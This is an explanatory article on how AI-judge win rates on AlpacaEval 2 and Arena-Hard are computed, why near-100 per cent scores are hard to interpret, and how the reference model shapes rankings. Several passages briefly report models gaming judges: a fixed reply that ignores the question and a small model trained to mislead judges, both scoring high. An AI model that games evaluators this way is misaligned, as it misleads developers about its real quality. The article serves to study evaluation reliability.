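# What High Win Rates from AI Judges Show: Ceilings, Hidden Biases and Uncertainty

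## How is a judge-based win rate computed?

Developers of language models need to tell whether a new version is better than the last. A script can mark multiple-choice questions against an answer key, but open-ended requests, such as writing a cover letter or explaining an inheritance dispute, have many acceptable answers. Since about 2023, developers have routinely used another language model, the judge, to mark these open-ended tasks. The judge reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. One answer comes from the candidate, the model under evaluation, and the other from a reference model (also called a "baseline" or "anchor"), which is the same for every candidate. A candidate's win rate is roughly the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

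Judge-based win rates appeal to developers mostly because they are cheap. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that testing one model on their benchmark, Arena-Hard, costs $20. Collecting enough human votes to rank a model costs far more and takes longer, so a developer can hardly use human voters to compare twenty half-trained versions in a week. Tests with an answer key are also expensive to write. The same paper notes that GPQA, a set of 500 hard science questions, cost more than $120,000 to create, whereas finding suitable Arena-Hard prompts by automatically searching real users' requests cost about $500.

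Using one fixed reference model also reduces the number of comparisons, since the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to cover every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, but 16,500 to compare the models with a single reference.

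### From two answers to a percentage

AlpacaEval 2 is the simpler of the two benchmarks discussed in most of the research. It has 805 prompts from five older collections of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, is both the reference model and the judge, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

Suppose one of the prompts asks for a packing list for a week of winter camping. The candidate writes a list. GPT-4 Turbo's list is already on file, because the reference answers stay the same from one candidate to the next. A program puts the request and both lists in front of the judge, in random order, and asks which list is better. A language model works by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so the verdict can be a number instead of a bare choice: say, a probability of 0.9 that the candidate's list is better. The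 program does this for all 805 prompts and takes the mean. If f(x) is the judge's probability for the candidate on prompt x, and N is the number of prompts, then

win rate = 100 × (1/N) × Σ f(x).

A single prompt can therefore move the score by at most 100/805, or about 0.12 percentage points.

Averaging the judge's probabilities can give a different win rate from counting wins. If the judge gives the candidate 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the mean is 0.6, so the win rate is 60 per cent. Counting wins would give 67 per cent, because the candidate is ahead on two of the three prompts. The gap can be much larger. A candidate given 0.51 on every prompt would have a win rate of 100 per cent by counting but only 51 per cent by averaging. An average of 100 per cent requires a probability of 1 on every prompt.

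Dubois and colleagues point out two properties that make the win rate easier to interpret. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent, and swapping the candidate and reference models gives 100 minus the original score. For example, if a candidate scores 60 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo scores 40 per cent against the candidate. A score of 50 per cent therefore means parity with one particular model, not a fixed level of quality.

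### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard requires more work from the judge and discards less of its output. Li and colleagues built the first version, v0.1, from 200,000 user requests to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. They sorted the requests into about 4,000 topics, had a language model score each request on seven qualities (such as whether it was specific or needed expert knowledge), and kept 500. The reference model was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the usual judge was again GPT-4 Turbo.

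The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the two answers and returns one of five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which announced the benchmark, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted big losses to lower a model's score more than small ones, because this separated models better. According to Yorke (2026) in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the scoring rule gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one and splits a tie equally between the two models.

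This choice matters more than it may seem. For example, ten verdicts on a candidate might consist of four strong wins, three slight wins, a tie, a slight loss and a strong loss. Here are three defensible ways to score them.

- Space the five labels evenly from 0 to 1 and average them, and the candidate gets 70 per cent.
- Ignore the strength of each preference and count a tie as half, and it gets 75.
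- Apply Arena-Hard's weights and there are 15.5 wins out of a weighted 20, which is 77.5.

Published scores for the same model can differ in this way. Li and colleagues' 2024 leaderboard lists a win rate of 79.3 per cent for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a data page that scores GPT-4's verdicts on an evenly spaced scale, reports 0.666 for the same Claude against the same reference model. Neither number is wrong, and the scoring rule probably accounts for most of the difference, but a reader who saw the two numbers in separate papers might well conclude that the model had changed.

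Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. Yorke counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set, where the reference model is OpenAI's o3-mini. The reference model for creative writing is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

It is harder to determine which model acted as the judge. The benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5, with an adjustment for writing style, as the official configuration, and GPT-4.1 as an alternative for people who use OpenAI's service. But GPT-4.1 is the default in the code that Yorke ran. Published papers use both. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training models from feedback, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Liu and colleagues treat GPT-4.1 as the standard judge. Some papers use neither. *SPARD* (2026),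 another paper on training methods, reports creative-writing results under the name Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4o as judge and o1 as reference model. Readers therefore cannot identify the reference model or the judge from the benchmark's name alone.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 500 hard, 250 creative |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) |
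| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 (official) or GPT-4.1 (code default) |
| Verdict | probability | five labels | five labels |
| Answer order | random | both | both |

### Why the order of the answers matters

The last row of the table covers position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Some judges favour the first answer and others the second. Suppose a judge gives the first of two identical answers a probability of 0.6. If the candidate always went first, a model would score 60 per cent against itself instead of the 50 per cent it should.

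AlpacaEval 2 puts the candidate first on a random half or so of the prompts. Over hundreds of prompts, the advantage of going first roughly evens out, though it still affects each verdict. Arena-Hard instead judges every pair twice, once in each order, so it needs 1,000 judgments for 500 prompts. In the example, the candidate gets 0.6 when it goes first and 0.4 when it goes second, which average to 0.5, the correct score for two identical answers.

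Swapping the order of the answers keeps position bias from giving any candidate an unfair advantage, but it can't recover the preferences that the bias hides. If a judge always picks the first answer, judging each pair in both orders gives every candidate one win and one loss per prompt. Every candidate then finishes on exactly 50 per cent, and the scores carry no information about the models. A milder bias turns some real preferences into ties.

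### People's votes and the Bradley-Terry model

An AI judge stands in for people, so developers check its ranking of models against a human one. They usually use the ranking from Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied Arena-Hard's prompts. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena; its *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models joining the rankings in October 2026. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the site, calls it the de facto standard for comparing models. Dubois and colleagues call its votes a "silver standard" because internet users may judge answers by surface features and miss factual errors.

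Arena has no fixed reference model. Visitors see many different pairs, and a model that happened to meet weak opponents would have a flattering share of wins. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, corrects for this. It gives every model i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, and the difference s_i − s_j equals the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that i beats j.

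Leaderboards usually display the strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. On that scale a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, 200 points means 76 per cent, and 400 points about 91. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's ranking software, includes a sample table from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stands at 1124 and OpenAI's o3 at 1079. The 45-point gap between them sounds like a lot. It amounts to about 56 votes in every 100 for Gemini. (The software borrows Elo's scale but not the chess procedure of updating ratings after each game. With that procedure the ratings depend on the order in which the votes happen to come in, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues give this as the reason for fitting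 all the votes at once.)

The same statistical model can use two candidates' win rates against a common reference model to predict how often one would beat the other. If candidate A scores 60 per cent against the reference model and candidate B scores 40, their log-odds are 0.41 and −0.41. The difference of 0.81 implies that A would beat B about 69 per cent of the time. This prediction assumes that one number per candidate is enough to predict the judge's preferences, which may not be true, because a judge may prefer A to the reference model and the reference model to B, yet still prefer B to A.

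Arena-Hard also fits a Bradley-Terry model to its verdicts, then converts each candidate's fitted strength back into a win rate against the reference model. Because Arena-Hard compares each candidate only with the reference model, the fitted strength depends only on the candidate's weighted share of wins, and converting it back returns that same share. It is therefore a little puzzling that Li and colleagues found the result more stable than a plain win rate. The fit does become useful once the regression includes other terms, such as answer length.

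An Arena rating converted into a percentage predicts how visitors would vote on the requests they bring to the site, whereas AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores average one judge model's verdicts on a fixed list of prompts. The percentages are therefore not interchangeable, so researchers mostly compare the order of the models instead.

### Confounders and mediators

Much of the research on judges is about whether something other than quality affects the verdicts. For instance, longer answers tend to win, and some models write longer answers than others. Papers often call length a confounder, but the word has a narrower meaning in statistics, and the difference affects what a correction can achieve.

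Suppose that people who cycle to work have fewer heart attacks than people who drive. One reason may be that younger people are more likely to cycle, and less likely to have a heart attack however they travel. Age is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and researchers will overestimate the benefit of cycling unless they adjust for it. Another reason may be that cycling makes people fitter, which protects the heart. Fitness is a mediator, a step through which cycling has its effect. Adjusting for fitness changes the question to whether cycling helps the heart apart from making people fitter.

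In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, length is a mediator, because the choice of model affects how long the answers are, and their length affects the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat it that way in the regression they use to hold length constant, although, like most of the field, they also use "confounder" loosely for any feature besides quality that sways the judge and differs between models. Confounders in the strict sense are less likely in these benchmarks than on Arena, because every candidate answers the same prompts and is compared with the same opponent. But differences in length can reflect differences in quality. If a candidate's packing list is longer because it includes the stove fuel and the spare gloves, a correction that holds length fixed may also remove some of the credit for including them.

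## What does a win rate near 100 per cent show?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 92.3 on Arena-Hard and a length-controlled win rate of 87.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. (Length control estimates what a candidate would have scored if its answers had been as long as the reference model's.) GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in both tests and received only R1's final answers, without the reasoning.

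Scores on the first version of Arena-Hard kept rising, and by May 2025 they had little room left to rise. That month the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) listed 95.6 for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 96.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same month the French developer Mistral reported 97.1 for its own Medium 3 and 97.3 for a DeepSeek model, in a table that NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* reproduces.

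Win rates near 100 per cent are also hard to compare across reports. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 82.7 in Alibaba's table and 91.8 in Mistral's, so it loses about half as often in Mistral's. Mistral ran every model through its own evaluation pipeline, and some difference in set-up probably explains the gap. A score of 97.1 for Medium 3 in one report and 96.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in another therefore doesn't show that Medium 3 was better.

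A high win rate does not require a useful model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 for a single fixed reply that ignored the question. Liu and colleagues (2026) got about 90 per cent on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, more than Gemini 2.5, with a small model that had learned to mislead judges. Most candidates don't try to mislead the judge, but a win rate near 100 per cent is difficult to interpret even when every answer is an honest attempt.

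### Percentage points and Elo points

Raising a win rate from 50 to 52 per cent adds about 14 Elo points, while raising it from 95 to 97 per cent adds about 92. The Elo scale is based on the odds of winning, and near 100 per cent a small change in the win rate changes the odds a lot. Going from 50 to 52 per cent takes a candidate from one win per loss to 1.08, while going from 95 to 97 per cent takes it from 19 wins per loss to about 32.

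On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, each rise amounts to about 16 more wins. For the candidate that started at 95 per cent, that cuts losses by two-fifths, from 40 to 24.

The second improvement may really be six times as large if the candidate has improved generally and the benchmark can register this only in the few remaining losses. But suppose that 16 of the 40 losses happened because an overcautious filter made the candidate refuse harmless requests, and the developer repairs only the filter. The score rises from 95 to 97, a 92-point Elo gain, which corresponds to the new version beating the old one 63 per cent of the time. Yet the two versions give the same answers to the other 789 prompts, so in a direct comparison the new one wins 16 times and ties the rest, for a win rate of 51 per cent.

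The log-odds scale correctly measures how much rarer the losses have become. Whether that reflects the candidate's general strength depends on what the losses were, so they are worth reading when the win rate is near the ceiling, and there are few enough to read in an afternoon.

### Uncertainty near the ceiling

The benchmark's prompts are a sample of the requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Assume for simplicity that the prompts are independent and that every verdict is a plain win (1) or loss (0). If the candidate's true chance of winning is p, one verdict has a variance of p(1−p), and the mean of n verdicts has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance:

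standard error of the win rate = √(p(1−p)/n).

Multiplying by 100 gives percentage points. To get the standard error in log-odds, multiply the win rate's standard error by the slope of the curve ln(p/(1−p)), which is 1/(p(1−p)). This gives

standard error of the log-odds = 1/√(np(1−p)),

and multiplying by 174 turns it into Elo points. The term p(1−p) is on top in the first formula and underneath in the second. As p approaches 1 that term approaches zero, so the error in percentage points shrinks while the error in Elo points grows. Here are the results for 805 prompts.

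| Win rate (%) | Losses | Elo lead over the reference model | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error (Elo points) | Extra wins from a 50-point Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 403 | 0 | 1.76 | 12 | 58 |
| 80 | 161 | 241 | 1.41 | 15 | 34 |
| 90 | 81 | 382 | 1.06 | 20 | 19 |
| 95 | 40 | 512 | 0.77 | 28 | 10 |
| 98 | 16 | 676 | 0.49 | 44 | 4 |
| 99 | 8 | 798 | 0.35 | 62 | 2 |

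A reader who looked only at the percentage points would think that the benchmark became more precise towards the top. The last column shows why this is misleading. Suppose a developer improves a candidate by 50 Elo points, enough to beat its previous version 57 per cent of the time. If the candidate started level with the reference model, it wins 58 more prompts, and the gain is about four standard errors. If it started at 98 per cent, it wins four more prompts, and the gain is barely more than one standard error. This is the ceiling effect. The improvement is equally real in both cases, but in the second the benchmark can hardly detect it. (A proper test of the gap between two candidates needs more than this table, because both scores are uncertain and both candidates answered the same prompts.)

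When a win rate is near 100 per cent, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of losses. For n prompts and a win rate p close to 1, np(1−p) is close to the number of losses, so the standard error in log-odds is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. Sixteen losses give an error of about 0.25, or 44 Elo points, whether they come from 805 prompts or 8,000. More prompts reduce the error only by adding losses. At a 98 per cent win rate, a developer would need more than 10,000 prompts to estimate the Elo difference as precisely as 805 prompts do at 50 per cent.

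Both formulas fail at exactly 100 per cent. The first gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain, and the second gives an infinite error. A better method is to work out which loss rates could plausibly have produced no losses. A candidate that loses 0.37 per cent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of winning 805 comparisons in a row. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any lead of about 970 Elo points or more, so two candidates that both score 100 per cent could be hundreds of points apart.

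These formulas are only approximate for the real benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses with the same mean, so its standard errors in percentage points are somewhat smaller. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, which at a 95 per cent win rate would raise the standard error from 28 Elo points to about 36. That estimate does not account for the extra weight Arena-Hard gives to strong preferences.

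A judge's mistakes can also cap win rates below 100 per cent. If a judge picks the worse answer on a random 3 per cent of prompts, a candidate that is better on every prompt will score 97, and no further improvement can raise its score. That score converts to an Elo lead of about 600 points, but the lead reflects the judge's error rate and doesn't measure how good the candidate is.

AI judges are sometimes inconsistent even on cases that look clear. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers three times with identical instructions. On prompts where the judge had strongly preferred the same answer in both orders in one run, the outcomes of the other two runs (win, tie or loss) differed 5.5 per cent of the time. This is not an error rate, because some of the differences were between a tie and a win or loss. Still, inconsistency of this size could easily account for the difference between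 two candidates that score 96 and 97.

Judges that score one answer at a time also hit a ceiling. *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries, reports how a judge scored three models on avoiding invented content, using three datasets in ten languages. All 90 average scores were between 9.95 and 10.00, too close together to help a company choose a model.

### How often a candidate wins, and by how much

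Even a perfectly measured win rate would mostly show how often a candidate wins, and only indirectly by how much. Suppose, for example, that experts could mark every answer out of 100, and that two candidates are each compared with a reference model that gets 60 on every prompt.

- Candidate A gets 62 on every prompt.
- Candidate B gets 85 on four-fifths of the prompts and 55 on the rest.

With a judge that always spots the better answer, A beats the reference model on 100 per cent of prompts and B beats it on 80 per cent. Yet B's average mark is 79 and A's is 62, and if the judge compared the two candidates directly, B would win on 80 per cent of prompts. The win rates against the reference model instead rank A above B, by an infinite margin in Elo points.

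Most people choosing an assistant for everyday work would want B. A might be the better choice for some uses, such as replacing a working system where any decline in quality would be harmful, because A is never worse than the reference model. A win rate of 100 per cent is good evidence that a model is consistently no worse than the reference, but poor evidence that it is much better.

A small advantage can produce a win rate near 100 per cent if the judge is consistent. Suppose the judge's impression of the difference between two answers varies around the true difference, following a bell curve. If the standard deviation is one mark, candidate A, with its two-mark advantage, wins about 98 per cent of comparisons. If it is five marks, candidate A wins only about 66 per cent. The win rate therefore measures the candidate's advantage relative to the judge's inconsistency, and a developer could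 raise it by 32 points by switching to the more consistent judge, without changing the candidate. For the same reason, if AI judges are more consistent than human voters, they will exaggerate the differences in strength that the voters perceive.

The advantage also need not be one of substance. Candidate A's two marks might come from catching an error that the reference model tends to miss, but they might equally come from a habit that the judge slightly favours, such as opening every answer with a one-line summary. Judges' random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a preference for something that appears in every answer does not. If the answers are otherwise equally good and the judge applies the preference consistently, a trivial habit can raise a candidate's win rate from 50 per cent to nearly 100.

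Arena-Hard's final score preserves less information about the strength of preferences than its five labels might suggest. Guo and colleagues list an Arena-Hard score of 92.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini. On Stanford AIMS Lab's evenly spaced scale, where 0.75 means "slightly better" and 1 means "much better", the same model averages 0.79, which is close to a slight preference.

As with the two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scoring rule can account for the difference. Take an invented mix of verdicts that fits the scores: 40 per cent strong wins, 42 per cent slight wins, 12 per cent ties, 5 per cent slight losses and 1 per cent strong losses. The evenly spaced average is 0.79, and Arena-Hard's weights give 92.3, but the candidate won only 82 per cent of the comparisons, or 88 per cent if ties count as half. A good candidate has many strong wins and hardly any strong losses, so giving strong preferences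 triple weight pushes its score towards 100. A score of 92 on Arena-Hard therefore does not mean that the candidate won 92 prompts in every 100.

### What a near-ceiling score supports

A score of 97 on the first version of Arena-Hard means that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, almost always preferred the candidate's answers to those of a March 2023 GPT-4 on the benchmark's 500 requests. This can be useful, since a developer who expected 97 and got 80 would know that something had gone wrong. The benchmark also still separates lower-scoring models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores of 60.6 for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and 89.5 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a gap far too large to be noise.

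The score is a bad guide to rank among strong models. The largest Qwen3 model can either reason at length before it answers or reply straight away. It solves 85.7 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with reasoning and 40.1 per cent without. Its Arena-Hard scores are 95.6 with reasoning and 96.1 without. The half-point difference amounts to two or three prompts, and it favours the mode that did far worse on AIME. The two modes may be about equally good at Arena-Hard requests, perhaps because most of them don't need long reasoning. But both modes beat the reference model in almost every comparison, so the scores can't show whether one mode's answers are much better than the other's.

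In a similar case from the R1 report, R1 and o1-mini are practically tied on Arena-Hard, at 92.3 and 92.0. On AlpacaEval 2, which has different prompts and a later GPT-4 as the reference model, R1 scores 87.6 and o1-mini 57.8. A reader who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would have expected the two models to be about equally good.

A model with a win rate near 100 per cent can also rank below many others on a different test. Mistral Medium 3 scored 97.1 on Arena-Hard, but at its release it ranked 25th of 115 models on a capability index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page. The two measures cover different abilities, so they don't have to agree.

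A model may score high partly because it was trained for this kind of contest. For R1's last stage of training, Guo and colleagues had another DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. R1 learned from those scores, among other signals, in the last 400 steps.

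Over that final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Its scores barely changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (91.0 to 90.8), and on the science questions of GPQA (71.2 to 71.5).

The gains may still have been worthwhile. Helpful, well-written answers are useful even if they add no knowledge, and R1 also got better at following precise instructions. Guo and colleagues kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that R1 would not simply learn to write more. But they also found that with too much training on the reward model, rewards kept climbing while performance on programming problems fell. The large jump in win rate mainly shows that R1 got better at producing the kind of answer that AI judges prefer.

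A near-ceiling score also does not establish that the answers are correct, because the judge only has to decide which of two answers is better, and both can be wrong. o1-mini scores 92.0 on Arena-Hard, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 80.4. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini answers 7.0 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answers 38.2 per cent. Someone who chose between them by win rate would therefore have picked the worse model for factual questions, although Arena-Hard was never meant to test obscure facts and o1-mini is much better at mathematics.

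A win rate near 100 per cent does not show that a model matches people, because the benchmarks contain no human answers to compare with. A candidate model could beat the 2023 version of GPT-4 on every request for a contract clause and still write worse clauses than a junior lawyer. Testing this would require qualified people to compare the model's clauses with the lawyer's.

A stronger reference model lowers candidates' win rates, leaving room for better candidates to score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini, the reference model for the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, scored 89.0 on the first version, according to the Qwen3 report. On the v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's published score is 48.6 per cent, according to Yorke. That is close to the middle of the scale, where similar candidates are easiest to tell apart. But the choice of reference model can also affect the candidates' ranking, which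 is why Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 reference models.

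## How does the choice of reference model change the ranking?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models in turn as the reference model, with the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and five judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each judge also compared every pair of models directly, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges. A Bradley-Terry fit to one judge's full set gives an all-pairs ranking, which a single reference model should ideally reproduce. As a second standard, the researchers used the models' Arena ratings from September 2025, which reflect human votes.

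They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Here are some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reference model | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with people's ranking | Informative comparisons (%) |
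|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5 |

The 22 models form 231 pairs. Using Gemma 3 27B as the reference model reverses the order of 5 of those pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking. Using o3 reverses 21, because o3 is the strongest model in the set. When the rankings are compared with people's votes, about 34% of pairs are in the wrong order with o3 as the reference, and about 21% with Qwen3 32B.

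Tau is high when the reference model ranks in the middle and low when it ranks near the top or bottom. The evidence is firmer for the strong end, where o3 was the worst reference model with all five judges and on both measures. At the weak end, Llama 4 Maverick was a poor choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges. In a test of 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, however, the problem was clearer at the weak end. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, had a tau of only 0.600 with the all-pairs ranking. The next worst, at 0.782, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its reference model.

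The reference models that best reproduce the all-pairs ranking aren't always the ones that agree best with people. Qwen3 235B reproduces the all-pairs ranking badly but comes second of the 22 on agreement with people. This is possible because DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking has a tau of only 0.495 with people's. The average over the 22 reference models is 0.480, so using a typical reference model lowers agreement with people very little, while using o3 lowers it a lot. Unfortunately, developers often pick the strongest available model.

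Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the reference model matters about as much as the judge. Switching judges changed the all-pairs ranking's agreement with people by up to 0.18, while switching reference models changed agreement by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly overstates the reference model's importance, because the best and worst of 22 reference models will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

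### Why a middling reference model works better

A win rate can separate two candidates only through prompts on which they get different verdicts against the reference model, which are called informative comparisons. In this invented example, experts have marked two candidates' answers to ten prompts. A strong reference model gets 9 out of 10 on every prompt, a middling one gets 6, and the judge always picks the answer with the higher mark.

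| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mark | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 | |
| B's mark | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | |
| A against the strong model | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | win | loss | loss | loss | 1 |
| B against the strong model | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | 0 |
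| A against the middling model | win | win | win | win | loss | win | win | loss | loss | win | 7 |
| B against the middling model | loss | loss | loss | win | loss | win | win | win | loss | win | 5 |

A has the better answer on seven of the ten prompts. Against the strong reference model, A and B get different verdicts only on prompt 7, so A ranks above B because of that one prompt. Against the middling reference model, they get different verdicts on four prompts. A very weak reference model that scored 3 on every prompt would lose all twenty comparisons, so the candidates would tie.

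If a share q of the candidates beats the reference model on a given prompt, two candidates picked at random get different verdicts with a probability of about 2q(1−q). That is 50 per cent when half the candidates win, 18 per cent when a tenth do, and zero when none does. A mid-ranked reference model keeps q near a half on more prompts, so more pairs of candidates get different verdicts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. Even so, 45 per cent of its comparisons were informative, and o3-mini reached 61 per cent, above the formula's maximum of 50, because the study uses Arena-Hard's five labels and counts a slight loss and a heavy loss as different verdicts. A win rate that ignored the strength of preferences would have fewer informative comparisons.

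Across the 22 reference models, the share of informative comparisons accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in how closely each model's ranking agrees with the all-pairs ranking, as measured by tau. Whether a reference model is middling depends on the candidates, so one that suits a mixed field of 22 will be too weak for comparing the five best models in the world.

### How many prompts does a small difference need?

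The same study works out how many prompts a benchmark needs to tell two candidates apart. It uses the sign test, which ignores the prompts where the candidates get the same verdict and asks whether one of them did better on more than half of the rest. If the better candidate's true share of the informative comparisons is p, the number required is

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

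The constant 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a split of 55 to 45, n is 617 informative comparisons. The number of prompts needed is 617 divided by the share of prompts that give an informative comparison.

| Split of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Prompts needed at 61% informative (o3-mini) | Prompts needed at 45% informative (o3) |
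|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts are more than enough to detect a 60 to 40 split with either reference model, but too few to detect a 55 to 45 split even with the best one. At an average informative share, a test that also uses the size of each difference reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to about 930, which is still more than 750.

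These numbers are somewhat optimistic. The test is one-sided, so it suits a developer who only wants to know whether the new version is better than the old. Someone who doesn't know in advance which of two candidates is stronger would need 783 informative comparisons instead of 617. The calculation also applies the average informative share to every pair, but two very similar candidates probably get the same verdict more often than the average pair does.

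A shortage of informative comparisons may not be o3's only problem as a reference model. By the formula above, 750 prompts can detect a split of about 56 to 44 with o3-mini and about 57 to 43 with o3, a modest difference. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts, the average reference model's ranking agreed with people as well as the all-pairs ranking did at around 600 prompts, while o3's ranking agreed much less even at 750. One possible reason is that a ranking against o3 depends mostly on the minority of prompts where o3 is beatable, and those may not be typical of the benchmark.

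### When verdicts go round in a circle

Ranking candidates through a reference model takes for granted that a judge that prefers A to the reference model and the reference model to B also prefers A to B. A judge with perfectly steady standards can break this rule. Imagine one that prefers whichever answer is ahead on at least two of three qualities, and three answers that rank as follows:

- accuracy: A, then B, then C
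- clarity: B, then C, then A
- tone: C, then A, then B

A judge might compare answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and prefer the one that is better on at least two of them. Suppose answer A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. If B is the reference answer, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, even though the judge prefers C when comparing the two directly.

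Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, on AlpacaEval's prompts. In four trios of models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of the prompts. The highest rate came from the trio whose members were all close in strength, which is where a developer most needs the ranking to be right. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent for every trio. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes), so the weaker judge did little better than chance.

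Position bias explains part of this. On more than 96 per cent of the prompts, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences. But GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduced position bias but led to more cycles, as did allowing ties.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that single verdicts can be circular, but expect the cycles to average out over hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues' own results give this some support. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models, judging each pair in both orders, and found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. They did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo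 should therefore also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent.

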